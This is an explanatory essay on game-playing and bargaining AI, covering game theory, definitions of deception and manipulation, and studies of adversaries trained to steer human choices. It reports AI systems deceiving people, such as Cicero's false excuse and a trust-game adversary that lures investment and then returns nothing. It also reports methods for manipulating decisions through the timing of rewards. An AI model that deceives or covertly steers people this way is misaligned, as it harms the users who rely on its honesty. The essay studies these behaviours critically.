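# How game-playing and negotiating AI systems exploit people, and how people exploit them

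## Bluffing, deceiving and exploiting: the terms and the basic game theory

Computer programs have played games against people since the 1950s, and programs that bargain with people followed decades later. Many of them win by exploiting their opponents, which means finding a regular weakness in how a particular opponent plays, bargains or decides, and gaining from it. People exploit programs in the same way.

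Some of these tactics are ordinary play. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), a survey of systems that mislead people, describes a hand in which Pluribus, a poker program from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, bet heavily without the best cards and scared professional players into folding. Bluffing like this is part of poker. The survey also covers Cicero, Meta's program for the board game Diplomacy, which explained a ten-minute outage to a human player by claiming to be on the phone with its girlfriend. Diplomacy players expect lies about the war on the board, but this lie was about something outside the game. Explaining the difference between the two cases requires some terms, and the mathematical ones come first because the others depend on them.

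### Matching pennies

Two players each hide a coin, heads or tails up, and reveal their coins at the same time. If the coins match, one player (the matcher) wins 1 from the other. If they differ, the matcher loses 1. This is a zero-sum game because one player's gain equals the other's loss.

A strategy is a full plan for playing a game: what the player will do in every situation that can come up. In matching pennies the plans are short, and "always show heads" is one of them. A mixed strategy leaves the choice to chance at set probabilities, for instance heads six times in ten. Suppose the matcher shows heads with probability p and the opponent with probability q. The coins match with probability pq + (1−p)(1−q) and differ with probability p(1−q) + (1−p)q. Subtracting the second from the first gives the matcher's expected gain per round:

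(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Each factor measures how far one player leans towards heads. When both lean the same way, the matcher profits.

If the opponent shows heads 60% of the time, the second factor becomes 0.2 and the matcher's gain is 0.2 × (2p − 1), which is largest when p is 1. The matcher's best response, meaning the strategy that earns most against this opponent, is therefore to show heads every time, which earns an average of 0.2 a round. But an opponent who notices can show tails every time and win 1 a round, so the matcher loses in one round what it would expect to win in five.

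| Matcher shows heads | Expected gain if the opponent stays at 60% heads | Expected loss if the opponent switches to all tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always (p = 1) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 60% of the time (p = 0.6) | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Half the time (p = 0.5) | 0 | 0 |

If both players show heads half the time, neither can do better by changing alone, because each player's average payoff is zero whatever they show. A set of strategies with this property, one per player, is called a Nash equilibrium, and matching pennies has only this one. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player's average payoff at equilibrium is called the value of the game, which is 0 here. The exploitability of a strategy is how far its average payoff falls below that value when the opponent plays a best response. The last column of the table shows each strategy's exploitability.

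In the table, the matcher gains 0.2 against this opponent for each unit of exploitability it takes on. A stronger habit raises that gain, to 0.8 per unit against an opponent who plays heads 90% of the time. But no choice of p lets the matcher exploit an opponent in this game without becoming exploitable itself.

The trade is worth making only if the matcher is confident enough that the opponent's habit will last. Suppose the opponent either keeps showing heads 60% of the time or switches to all tails. Always showing heads then comes out ahead on average only if the chance that the habit lasts is above five in six. The matcher also has to detect the habit first. A player who is equally likely to show heads or tails will show 12 or more heads in 20 rounds about one time in four, so 20 rounds are weak evidence of a habit. Over 100 rounds, such a player will show 60 or more heads only about 3%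 of the time.

*Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) warns that a full best response to an estimated strategy can be very exploitable if the estimate is wrong, and that an opponent may play one way at first to make it wrong. For example, *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) describes an algorithm called Deviation-Based Best Response, which plays roughly the equilibrium for a set number of rounds while it records the opponent's moves, then switches to a best response and keeps updating its record. In matching pennies, an opponent can mislead a simple version of this algorithm. While the matcher is showing heads half the time, the opponent can show heads 100 times in a row without losing anything on average. When the matcher switches to its best response, which is always heads, the opponent changes to tails. A matcher that weighs all rounds equally will keep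 showing heads for about another 100 rounds and lose every one.

Staying at equilibrium avoids all this, but it can mean winning less. According to *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026), an equilibrium player can give up as much as the whole best-response gain against a fixed weak opponent, which is 0.2 a round in the example. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, call equilibrium play overly conservative against such opponents and note that programs built on it tend to win only slightly. In matching pennies, the extreme case, an equilibrium player wins nothing on average against any opponent. In poker, an equilibrium player can profit from opponents' mistakes without looking for them, because some plays are bad against almost any opponent. Equilibrium play is safe in two-player zero-sum games,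 but not in general in bargaining or games with more players.

Many strong game programs learn their strategies through self-play, in which a system trains by playing many games against copies of itself. In matching pennies, a copy that started to favour heads would lose to a copy that had learned to match it, and the losses would push it back. With a suitable learning rule, play averages out to roughly half heads and half tails, without any records of human games. However, training penalizes only the weaknesses that the copies happen to find in each other.

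### Bluffs, feints, lies and broken promises

Baiting an opponent with a false habit misleads them without words. A bluff can do the same by making a weak hidden position look strong, within the rules of the game, as the Pluribus bet did. A feint is a visible move meant to draw the opponent's attention or forces to the wrong place. According to Park and colleagues, AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, learned to send troops as a distraction to an area it was not going to attack.

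On the traditional account, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and intends the listener to believe. Whether programs have beliefs is disputed, so a workable definition for them is a statement that the speaker presents as true but has reason to treat as false. A buying program lies in this sense if its instructions give it a budget of 100 and it tells the seller that it cannot go above 80.

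Promises are harder to classify because, as Park and colleagues observe, the speaker must be honest when making a commitment and must then keep it. Suppose a selling program promises to hold a price until Friday but raises it on Thursday. If it planned the increase when it made the promise, the promise was also a lie. If it recalculated on Thursday, it didn't lie, but the buyer is just as badly off. The term "broken commitment" covers both cases because it means saying one will take an action and then not taking it, whether or not one planned to break the promise.

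Deception and manipulation are broader terms that concern the effect on the other person. Deception means regularly causing false beliefs in others to achieve some end other than the truth. It doesn't require a false statement. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, gives the example of a politician who says that some people may have to pay higher taxes under a plan that will raise everyone's. Manipulation means steering someone's choices in ways that bypass or corrupt their judgement. It can also use true statements. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, imagine keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes.

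Carroll and colleagues say manipulation differs from persuasion and coercion in being covert. People who know that someone is influencing them are being persuaded if they meaningfully assent and coerced if they don't. Carroll and colleagues also treat deception as a special case of manipulation, but Cohen (2020), in *Manipulation and Deception*, keeps the two separate. He ties deception to intentionally convincing someone of a falsehood and holds that it is normally a worse wrong than manipulation.

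Tarsney's definitions of deception and manipulation are probably the easiest to apply to a transcript. Deception moves a person's beliefs, and manipulation their choices, away from those they would endorse if they had all the relevant information and enough time to think. A bargaining program that pretends to want an item it has no use for is deceiving the other side. One that times its offer for when a customer is most tired is manipulating her, even if everything in the offer is true.

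### Can a program deceive without believing anything?

In people, deception ordinarily involves an intention to mislead and a belief that the message is false. Whether any program has intentions or beliefs is disputed, so Park and colleagues define deception by behaviour, as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. On this definition, an investigator has to show that the system regularly leaves people believing something false and that this pattern serves some other outcome, typically the one its developers trained it to reach. Tarsney defends this approach on practical grounds, arguing that a system able to talk consumers into a harmful purchase is dangerous regardless of what goes on inside it.

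The usual objection is that too much then counts as deception. Park and colleagues, for example, include chatbots that repeat common misconceptions, such as the idea that cracking one's knuckles leads to arthritis, on the grounds that developers trained these systems to predict text and not to be accurate. Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, illustrates the objection with an invented case. A language model has picked up from internet forums the false claim that a seahorse emoji exists. When a user asks about it, the model says there is one and links to a forum post, and the user believes it. This looks like an error rather than deception, since the answer matches the model's own information. Thormann aims the objection at Tarsney's definition and a related one by the philosopher Leonard Dung, but it seems to apply to the knuckle-cracking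 example too, because the two cases are so similar.

Thormann would reserve the term "strategic deception" for systems with internal states that work like a belief that the claim is false and a desire that the listener accept it. This standard is easier to meet than it sounds, because on his account even a thermostat has states that work a little like beliefs and desires. The thermostat cannot deceive because its states concern only temperature, not what anyone else believes. A program trained on a single game could qualify if it had learned which moves lead opponents to which false conclusions and chose its moves accordingly.

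A machine's behavior can also look deceptive by chance. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a machine that flips two coins, one to decide whether it will trade on insider information and the other to decide whether it will admit to doing so. A quarter of the time it announces that it will trade and will not admit it. This looks like deceit, but the machine does not select concealment for its misleading effect. The example is a weaker counterexample to Park and colleagues' definition than it first appears, because that definition requires a systematic pattern that serves some outcome, and the coin flips serve none.

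The more useful part of Shkolnikov's paper is a test that compares falsehoods that help a system with falsehoods that don't. A system that denies trades it made, but does not confess to trades it never made, is misreporting when doing so helps it. He uses bluffing in poker as the baseline because misrepresenting a hand there plainly raises expected winnings.

This test works well in games and structured bargaining because the payoffs are explicit, and an experimenter can change them to see whether the false signals change too. The behavioural definition is therefore adequate for programs built to play a game, and the objection to it is much weaker. The objection applies again to language models that negotiate or run a shop, because their false statements may just be mistakes.

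When the survey came out in a journal in May 2024, Michael Rovatsos of the University of Edinburgh objected, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to paper suggesting AI systems are already skilled at deceiving*, that bluffing in poker and backstabbing in Diplomacy are within the rules and that human players know to expect them. In the same collection, Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds found the definition careful and the examples convincing. They can both be right. The survey's definition concerns what happens to people's beliefs and leaves open the question of fairness, so a bluff may be deceptive in the survey's sense and still be fair.

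### Three questions for every case

Whether anyone has a complaint depends partly on whether they knew they faced a machine. Rovatsos thinks people should always know when they are dealing with an AI system, whether or not it might deceive them, and Park and colleagues want "bot-or-not" laws to require this disclosure. Rovatsos also thinks players who face an AI should know that it can deceive them. People who know they face a machine can allow for that. The girlfriend message may have raised the human player's trust by making the program pass for a person.

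Whether a tactic is permitted depends partly on the rules, which are written down in poker but mostly set by custom in bargaining. Hagglers generally expect the other side to hide its reservation price, the worst price it would still accept, but not to invent a rival bidder. Permission also depends on real consent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes that manipulation is commonly thought to undermine consent.

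One question is whether anyone lost something outside the game. Chips in a research match are part of the game, and a gambler's stake arguably is too, though Shkolnikov is right that even old poker-playing computers harmed gamblers. But a shop owner whose program gives away the stock loses something they never staked, as does a customer who overpays because a sales program lied about other buyers' offers.

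## Machines that learn a person's habits, from coin guessing to steering choices

In matching pennies, a player with a habit loses to anyone who finds it. In the 1950s, two researchers at Bell Telephone Laboratories built machines that searched for such habits. *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (Hagelbarger, 1956) describes one made of relays, the electrical switches used in telephone exchanges. The machine played a penny-matching game against people and other machines. Hagelbarger hoped that machines able to adjust to changing conditions would help the telephone industry, whose many customers had changing needs.

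His colleague Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described a similar machine in a 1953 memo, "A Mind-Reading (?) Machine". Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) quotes its rules and calls an online version very difficult to beat.

### How Shannon's machine worked

The machine makes a hidden guess about whether the player will move a lever left or right, and then the player moves it. The machine scores a point if the guess is correct, and the player scores one if it is wrong.

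The machine distinguishes eight situations, based on whether the player won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether they stayed on the same side or switched between them. For each situation, it records whether the player stayed or switched next, rather than how often they went left. If the player did the same thing the last two times a situation came up, the machine guesses that they will do it again. Otherwise it guesses at random.

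An invented game shows the rules at work. The player in it tends to switch after winning twice on the same side.

| Round | Player's last two rounds | Player's choice | Machine's guess | Point goes to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None yet | Left | Right (random) | Player |
| 2 | None yet | Left | Right (random) | Player |
| 3 | Won, stayed, won | Right (switches) | Right (random) | Machine |
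| 4 | Won, switched, lost | Right (stays) | Left (random) | Player |
| 5 | Lost, stayed, won | Right (stays) | Left (random) | Player |
| 6 | Won, stayed, won | Left (switches) | Right (random) | Player |
| 7 | Won, switched, won | Left (stays) | Right (random) | Player |
| 8 | Won, stayed, won | Right (switches) | Right (predicted) | Machine |

The machine first records the habit in round 3. The same situation returns in round 6, but one record isn't enough, so the machine still guesses at random. By round 8 it has two matching records and predicts the switch. The player leads six points to two after that round, but only through luck, since seven of the machine's eight guesses were random.

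How much the machine gains depends heavily on how strong the habit is. Suppose the player switches with probability p each time a given situation comes up, whatever they did there before. In the long run the machine guesses correctly in that situation with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If p is 0.8, this comes to 68%. If p is 0.6, it is only 52%, which is hard to tell from chance in a short game. A machine programmed with the habit from the start would be right 80% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second.

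Waiting for a second matching record doesn't lower the machine's score against a player like this. When the last two records differ, the more recent one is as likely to be "stay" as "switch", so following it would be no better than guessing at random. The rule also limits how much a player who knows how the machine works can win. If the machine always followed the latest record, such a player could do the opposite every time and win every round. Against Shannon's rule, the player does best by behaving the same way twice in each situation, then the other way twice, and so on. The machine then makes a prediction half the times that situation comes up and is wrong each time, while the player wins half of the remaining rounds by chance, for a total of 75% of the points.

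### Why people are predictable

A player who chose at random would hold either machine to an even score on average, but people are bad at choosing at random. *Rock Breaks Scissors* (2023), a blog review of William Poundstone's book of the same name, describes an experiment by Chapanis, an industrial designer who worked at Bell Labs in the 1950s. He asked students to write out 2,520 random digits and analysed how random they were. Poundstone uses the experiment to show that people are often predictable when they try to be random.

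People struggle to choose randomly because each choice should be independent of the ones before it, but they remember those choices and try to make the whole sequence look random. Real random sequences often look wrong to people because they contain long runs. For instance, 20 tosses of a fair coin have a 77% chance of including at least one run of four or more identical results. Someone who feels that three heads in a row is enough will switch too often.

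Choosing left and right equally often isn't enough to make a player unpredictable. A player who alternates perfectly goes left exactly half the time, so a machine that only counted lefts would find no pattern, but Shannon's machine would quickly learn to predict every move. Tossing a real coin for each move helps because the player's memory no longer affects the choice.

People also find it hard to learn how an adaptive opponent plays. In *Evaluating Models of Human Behavior*, participants played against a defender that used a fixed strategy, a random strategy based on game theory, or a strategy that adapted during the game. They had the most difficulty learning against the adaptive defender.

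### Training a system to steer choices

Shannon's machine predicted people's choices but had little influence over them. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan built systems that influence choices by controlling what people experience.

Dezfouli and colleagues began with records of people doing a task under ordinary conditions. They fitted a recurrent neural network to these records, which is a model that processes a sequence step by step and carries forward a summary of the earlier steps. At each step the network takes in the person's last action, the reward it brought and anything new on the screen, then gives a probability for each possible next action. Fitting adjusts the network until it gives high probabilities to the actions people took. The resulting "learner model" can be very small. In their *Supplementary Information for Adversarial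 vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, they report using ten cells for human choices between two options, eight for a reaction task and three for a trust game.

They then froze the learner model and trained a second system, the adversary, against it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The adversary decides, for instance, which choices pay off, and it earns a reward when the learner model behaves as the designers want. Training on live people would have been too slow. For the two-option task, the team compared adversaries trained for up to 900,000 steps.

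Finally, they tested the adversaries on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. In two of the three tasks, the learner model no longer chose actions, but it still updated its summary after each of the person's actions and passed it to the adversary. The adversary was therefore playing an approximate best response to a model of people in general, and could adjust that response to each person's history.

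| Task | What the adversary controlled | Constraint | People in the fitting data | People tested | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing between two options | When each option paid | Exactly 25 rewards assigned to each option | 484 | 157 | People chose the target option 70% of the time; an even split would be 50% |
| Go/no-go | The order of the signals | 90% "go" signals | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 with a random order |
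| Trust game | The share of money returned | Five possible repayment levels | 232 | 209 with a profit-seeking adversary, 155 with a fairness-seeking one | The first earned more than random repayment did; the second narrowed the gap in earnings |

#### Choosing between two options

In this task, people repeatedly chose between a left and a right square. They saw a smiling face, worth one cent, if the choice earned a reward and a sad face if it didn't. The adversary had to make people prefer one square, the target, without giving it more rewards than the other. Before each choice, it decided whether each square would earn a reward, and people saw the outcome only for the square they picked.

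To find out how the adversary did this, the researchers ran it against the learner model. The adversary first placed a series of rewards on the target. Once the model was reliably choosing the target, the adversary assigned rewards to the other square, where the model would not see them. It also rewarded the target less often, which saved some rewards for later and hardly changed the model's choices. If the model chose the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often.

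In another simulation, the learner model tended to go back to the target after trying the other square and getting nothing. The adversary exploited this habit by placing a reward on the other square immediately after each failed visit, when the model was about to leave. Both squares had the same number of rewards, but the model got nothing nearly every time it chose the other square.

The adversary got the model of human choice to pick the target 76.4% of the time, more often than it did with people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people they tested may have differed from those whose data were used to fit the model. They also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of what each option is worth. This adversary got Q-learning to pick the target 73.4% of the time, but the model of human choice only 58.1%. The adversary trained on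 human data got 55.2% from Q-learning. These results suggest that the method depends on a fairly accurate model of the learner being steered, and that people don't learn from rewards as Q-learning does.

#### Go/no-go

The go/no-go task tests whether people can hold back a response. Over 350 trials, participants had to press the space bar when they saw a common "go" signal, such as an orange circle, and do nothing for a rare "no-go" signal, such as a blue triangle. The adversary could change only the order of the signals, and it received no information about the participant.

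People whose signals came in random order made more mistakes on no-go signals later in the task, and the adversary put more of these signals towards the end. It still spread them out, because if they had all come at the end, people would have needed to stay alert only for a short stretch. The adversary caused 2.2 extra errors per person, an increase of 23%, although the error rate was still only about 3%. Dezfouli and colleagues argue that any significant change is an achievement in such a simple task. That seems fair, but the result is weak evidence that anyone could cause serious mistakes this way.

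#### The trust game

In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could invest any part of it with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled sum. When repayments were random, people generally invested more after getting back a larger share in the previous round.

One adversary was trained to maximize its own earnings. It started with high repayments, cut them sharply once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little early on, it returned up to 75% to draw out more investment. It made no statements, but its early repayments encouraged people to expect more than it later returned. This arguably counts as deception under Park and colleagues' behavioural definition.

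The other adversary was trained to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. It also opened generously when investments were low, because it had to encourage investment before it could even out the earnings. A person who invests x units keeps 20 − x, and the adversary receives 3x. If x is below 5, the adversary has less than the investor even when it returns nothing, so no repayment can make that round equal. If x is 10, the investor keeps 10 and the adversary receives 30, so returning a third leaves both with 20. Someone who had seen only the first few rounds would have had trouble telling which of the two adversaries they were playing.

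### The choice engineering competition

The two-option task came from a contest announced by Dan and Loewenstein (2019) in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. They wanted to know whether using quantitative models of choice could influence people more effectively than the qualitative principles psychologists usually rely on. Researchers submitted methods for assigning rewards over 100 choices, with 25 rewards for each option. Entrants fixed the reward schedule in advance in one track, and in the other they could use an algorithm that responded to each participant's choices.

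Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* reports that in the fixed track, a schedule based on CATIE, a mathematical model of how people choose, beat schedules based on Q-learning and schedules based on psychological intuition. In the adaptive track, by contrast, an entry by Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem relied on the informal idea that people like regular patterns. Their 2025 paper, *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, reports that this entry outperformed every other entry in either track.

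The algorithm, RaCaS ("Regularity as Carrot and Stick"), first rewards every second choice of the target option, then every third, fourth and fifth, before rewards become more frequent again towards the end. Trying the other option interrupts the pattern, which resumes only when the participant commits to the target again. As in the system that Dezfouli and colleagues trained, the other option mostly carries a reward when the participant is unlikely to pick it, and leftover rewards go into the last trials.

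Of the 3,521 people in the competition, 262 faced RaCaS, and they chose the target 69.8% of the time. Its two versions beat the best fixed schedule by roughly five percentage points. RaCaS could react to each participant and a fixed schedule couldn't, so this lead doesn't show that intuition beats mathematical models. A better comparison is with the adversary in the 2020 study, which also adapted to the individual and reached 70% on essentially the same task. The two systems faced different participants, so the comparison is only approximate. Still, a neural network trained on hundreds of people's choices seems to have had no clear advantage over a few hand-written rules.

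It is less certain that regularity caused participants to prefer the target. RaCaS also hid most of the other option's rewards, so participants who tried that option usually found little. An ordinary learner with no preference for patterns would also have come to prefer the target. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe this effect and acknowledge that they can't separate the appeal of regularity from other explanations, such as a feeling of control or a dislike of risk. A direct test of their idea would have to compare RaCaS with a version that hid the same rewards but gave the target's rewards irregularly.

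The cost to participants was small. On average they earned about 25 rewards, the amount expected from random choice. Those who split their choices fairly evenly earned 28, compared with 24.6 for everyone else facing RaCaS. Each reward was worth a cent, so the difference was about three cents.

### From the laboratory to real products

Deceptive Design's *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making* describes how companies exploit cognitive biases for commercial gain, and many products now control when their users get rewards. The experiments don't support using the 70% figure as a measure of what such products can do to people.

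The two squares differed only in their rewards, so participants had no reason to prefer one and could learn about them only through those rewards. A shopper choosing between two phones, however, may already prefer one and can read reviews or ask a friend. Influence that moves someone from indifference to a 70% preference might barely change a preference they already hold.

Field evidence also suggests that subtle influence usually has little effect. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nudges, which are small changes in how choices are presented. The average effect was 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The effect of RaCaS was 1.16 standard deviations, nearly 30 times as large. Some of that gap is probably because RaCaS was tested in a bare task rather than in ordinary life, but nudges are also usually simpler and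 don't adapt to each person over 100 choices.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues suggest treating their result as a lower bound on what RaCaS could do, because they made several design decisions arbitrarily and could improve them. This is reasonable for the competition task but not for real products, where the effect could shrink by much more than better tuning would add.

However, the experiments also limited the adversary in ways that wouldn't apply to a company. An app doesn't have to reward the choices its owner wants and the other choices equally. It can also follow someone for years rather than 100 clicks. And a company with millions of users might not need a learner model, because it can try different reward schedules on its users. Dezfouli and colleagues used a simulated person because they couldn't collect enough human data to train their adversary directly, which is much less of a problem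 for a large platform.

These studies show that the timing of rewards can steer people even when the totals are equal, but they give little idea of how strongly it does so in products. *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (2025), a review, finds that research on real-world information-based threats has developed largely apart from basic studies of how people process information.

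Later work has built on these laboratory experiments. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) uses the two-option task and the trust game to look for similar weaknesses in large language models. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues return to human choices and propose a way to detect manipulation from a product's records. They fit networks with only four hidden units to people's behaviour in the two-option and go/no-go tasks, then calculate where a person's tendency to choose an option would settle if it repeatedly gave no reward. Under adversarial rewards, this value moved from −0.24 to +1.11. If these figures are log-odds, the usual scale for such models, people would keep choosing the unrewarded option about 75% of the time, up from about 44%.

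Some people were much easier to steer than others. George and colleagues classified 36% of participants as resistant, and these people were close to indifferent between the options at baseline. Each person's resting point, measured beforehand, predicted their susceptibility (correlation −0.60). If this holds up outside the laboratory, auditors could identify the users most at risk before any manipulation began, and companies could use the same measurement to target them.

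The proposed audit would calculate each user's resting point and flag any that drifted outside the natural range. An auditor would first need to know that range, which is difficult if the product has shaped its users' behaviour since they joined. Drift can also have innocent causes, such as a user discovering that they like something. An experiment that randomly assigned some users to a neutral reward schedule would give clearer evidence, though the company would have to agree to run it.

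## Poker and Stratego: bluffs that come from equilibrium play

Unlike Shannon's machine, which won by predicting the person at the lever, the strongest poker programs mostly ignore who they are playing. They compute a strategy in advance through self-play, aiming for something close to a Nash equilibrium, and that strategy includes bluffs because poker can't be played well without them. John von Neumann, the founder of modern game theory, built his theory around such tactics. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) quotes his remark that "real life consists of bluffing, of little tactics of deception". But a bluff doesn't require insight into another person's mind, and a game with a single bet shows why.

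### The mathematics of one bet

Two players have put money into a pot of size P. One, the bettor, is equally likely to hold an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. The other, the caller, has a middling hand and doesn't know which the bettor holds.

The bettor can bet an amount B or check, which means betting nothing. After a check, the stronger hand wins the pot. After a bet, the caller can fold, which gives the bettor the pot, or call by matching the bet, in which case the stronger hand wins the pot and both bets.

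If the bettor only ever bet with unbeatable hands, the caller would always fold, and those hands would never win more than the pot. If the bettor bet every hand, half the bets would be bluffs and the caller would profit by always calling. The right amount of bluffing lies in between. Suppose a share x of the bets are bluffs. A call wins P + B against a bluff and loses B against an unbeatable hand, so its average gain is

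x(P + B) − (1 − x)B

Folding gains nothing. Calling and folding are equally good when x = B/(P + 2B), which is one third for a bet the size of the pot.

The caller faces a similar problem. If the caller calls with probability c, a bluff gains (1 − c)P − cB on average. This is zero when c = P/(P + B), which is one half for a pot-sized bet. At equilibrium, both players use these proportions.

| Size of bet | Share of bets that are bluffs | How often the caller calls |
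| --- | --- | --- |
| Half the pot | 25% | 67% |
| The pot | 33% | 50% |
| Twice the pot | 40% | 33% |

These formulas have no term for nerve, facial expressions or intent. A program will play the pot-sized game perfectly if it bets every unbeatable hand and bets each worthless hand with probability one half.

If the caller is a person who folds 60% of the time, each pot-sized bluff gains 0.6P − 0.4P = 0.2P on average. Yet the equilibrium bettor still averages 0.75P per hand, the same as against any other caller, because someone who folds too often also folds to the unbeatable hands. Bluffing with every worthless hand would raise the average to 0.8P, but it would drop to 0.5P if the caller noticed and began calling every bet. The bettor would be risking 0.25P to gain 0.05P, the same five-to-one ratio as in the coin game against someone who shows heads 60% of the time.

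Other mistakes do cost money against an equilibrium player. If a person playing as the bettor checks an unbeatable hand, they win only P. Betting the pot would have won 1.5P on average, because an equilibrium caller calls half the time. The caller gains half a pot on average from this mistake without having to detect it. Full-scale poker offers many more chances to make such mistakes.

### How a program learns to bluff

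Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players can bet any amount up to all their chips, has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points. Nobody can solve it with algebra. Programs instead use a procedure called counterfactual regret minimization:

1. The program plays a simulated hand against itself, choosing its actions at random to begin with.
2. At each decision, it calculates what every available action would have earned and subtracts what its current strategy earns on average. It adds the difference to a running total for that action, known as the action's regret.
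3. The next time it reaches the same situation, it favours actions with positive regret, typically in proportion to their totals.
4. After a very large number of hands, it averages the strategies it used along the way.

"Regret" here is only a number. "Counterfactual" refers to the actions the program didn't take. The program can calculate the results of those actions because it controls both sides.

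In the one-bet game, both players start by playing at random, so half of all bets are bluffs. Calling a pot-sized bet then gains half a pot on average, so the regret for calling grows and the caller calls more. Bluffs now lose money, and the bettor cuts back on them. Once bluffs are rare, calling loses money, the caller starts folding, and bluffing pays again. Play can keep swinging back and forth, but the average strategies approach the equilibrium, in which one bet in three is a bluff and the caller calls half the time. The same convergence holds for any two-player zero-sum game. The program ends up bluffing although nobody told it to and no step of the procedure refers to misleading anyone.

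### Three programs against professionals

Poker researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, abbreviated mbb. The big blind is a forced bet that one player makes before seeing any cards. According to Moravčík and colleagues, professionals consider 50 mbb a sizable margin, and a player who folded every hand would lose 750 mbb. In 2015, the program Claudico lost to a team of professionals by 91 mbb. The next three programs did much better.

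| Program and format | Human opponents | Hands | Program's win rate | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepStack, two players (2016) | 33 professionals | 44,852 | 492 mbb | More than 4 standard errors above zero |
| Libratus, two players (2017) | 4 specialists in the two-player game | 120,000 | 147 mbb | p = 0.0002 |
| Pluribus, one copy and five humans (2019) | 13 professionals | 10,000 | 48 mbb | Standard error of 25 mbb |
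| Pluribus, five copies and one human (2019) | Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson | 5,000 each | 32 mbb | Standard error of 22 mbb for Elias, who lost 40 |

DeepStack works out a new strategy at every decision instead of storing a complete one. It looks a few actions ahead and uses a neural network to estimate what each possible hand is worth beyond that point. After a correction that removes much of the luck, its win rate was 486 mbb, more than 20 standard errors above zero.

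That margin is weaker evidence about top players than it seems. Only 11 of the 33 professionals finished the requested 3,000 hands, and only the top three won prizes, so anyone who fell behind had a reason to gamble or stop trying. DeepStack beat the 11 who finished by an estimated 394 mbb. Its margin was statistically significant against all but one of them, who was losing by an estimated 70 mbb.

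Moravčík and colleagues also looked for weaknesses directly, with a method that uses a program's probabilities to search for a profitable response. Against three programs from the annual computer poker competition, the method won between 3,302 and 4,675 mbb, so each program could lose at least four times as much as a player who folds every hand. The method found no profitable response to DeepStack, but it only gives a minimum for exploitability, so a better search might find one.

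Libratus faced a harder test against four specialists in the two-player game: Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou. They played for 20 days and shared $200,000, with most of the money depending on how well they did relative to each other. Brown and Sandholm (2017) report that Libratus beat each of them. The paper gives no error margin for the match, but a p-value of 0.0002 implies a standard error of roughly 40 mbb.

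### How Libratus repaired its strategy overnight

Before the match, Libratus computed a plan for a simplified version of poker that allowed only certain bet sizes. In the first two of the four betting rounds, it usually rounded an unusual bet to a nearby size in that plan. Later in the hand, it calculated a new response to the exact bet.

Rounding a bet of $101 to $100 does almost no harm, but larger gaps can lose the program money. Suppose the pot in the one-bet game holds $100 and a person bets $150. The program should call 40% of the time. If it treats the bet as $200, it calls only a third of the time, and each $150 bluff earns the person about $17 on average. If it treats the bet as $100, it calls half the time, and each unbeatable hand earns the person an extra $15 on average. A professional who found such a gap could exploit it repeatedly. Libratus's plan included many bet sizes for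 the early rounds, so its gaps were smaller than these.

Each night, Libratus chose several of the first-round bet sizes that the four professionals, as a group, had used most that day, taking into account how common each was and how far it was from any size in its plan. It computed responses to them and added whichever were ready by morning. The professionals' unusual bets therefore revealed where the plan could be improved. Libratus also varied its own bet sizes by up to 8% from hand to hand so that its opponents had to keep adjusting.

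Brown and Sandholm distinguish these repairs from opponent exploitation, which they say Libratus avoided "to a first approximation". The repairs were closer to equilibrium play against a bet size, and would work against anyone who used it. In one partial exception, Libratus computed some responses as if the opponent would always choose the new size, which Brown and Sandholm call riskier and "even exploitative". It played these responses only when its opponent used that size most of the time.

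### Pluribus and the six-player game

Libratus was the first AI to reach superhuman performance in heads-up (two-player) no-limit hold'em, though Park and colleagues credit Pluribus. Pluribus won at six-player tables, where an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose on average, and where regret minimization may not reach an equilibrium at all. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), Brown and Sandholm therefore set the practical goal of consistently beating elite professionals.

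Pluribus learned its basic strategy by playing against copies of itself for eight days on one 64-core server, at a cost of about $144 in rented computing. It then refined that strategy during play by searching ahead. Carnegie Mellon University says all 13 professionals in the first experiment had won more than $1 million at poker. In the second experiment, one professional played against five copies of Pluribus. The copies couldn't adapt to one another's play, so they couldn't deliberately collude.

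Scientific American's *Humans Fold* notes that Pluribus won at a lower rate than the two-player programs. The evidence that it outplayed humans is weaker too, because a lead of 48 mbb with a standard error of 25 would occur by chance about 3% of the time between equally good players. But the second experiment also favored Pluribus, which makes luck less likely to explain the result.

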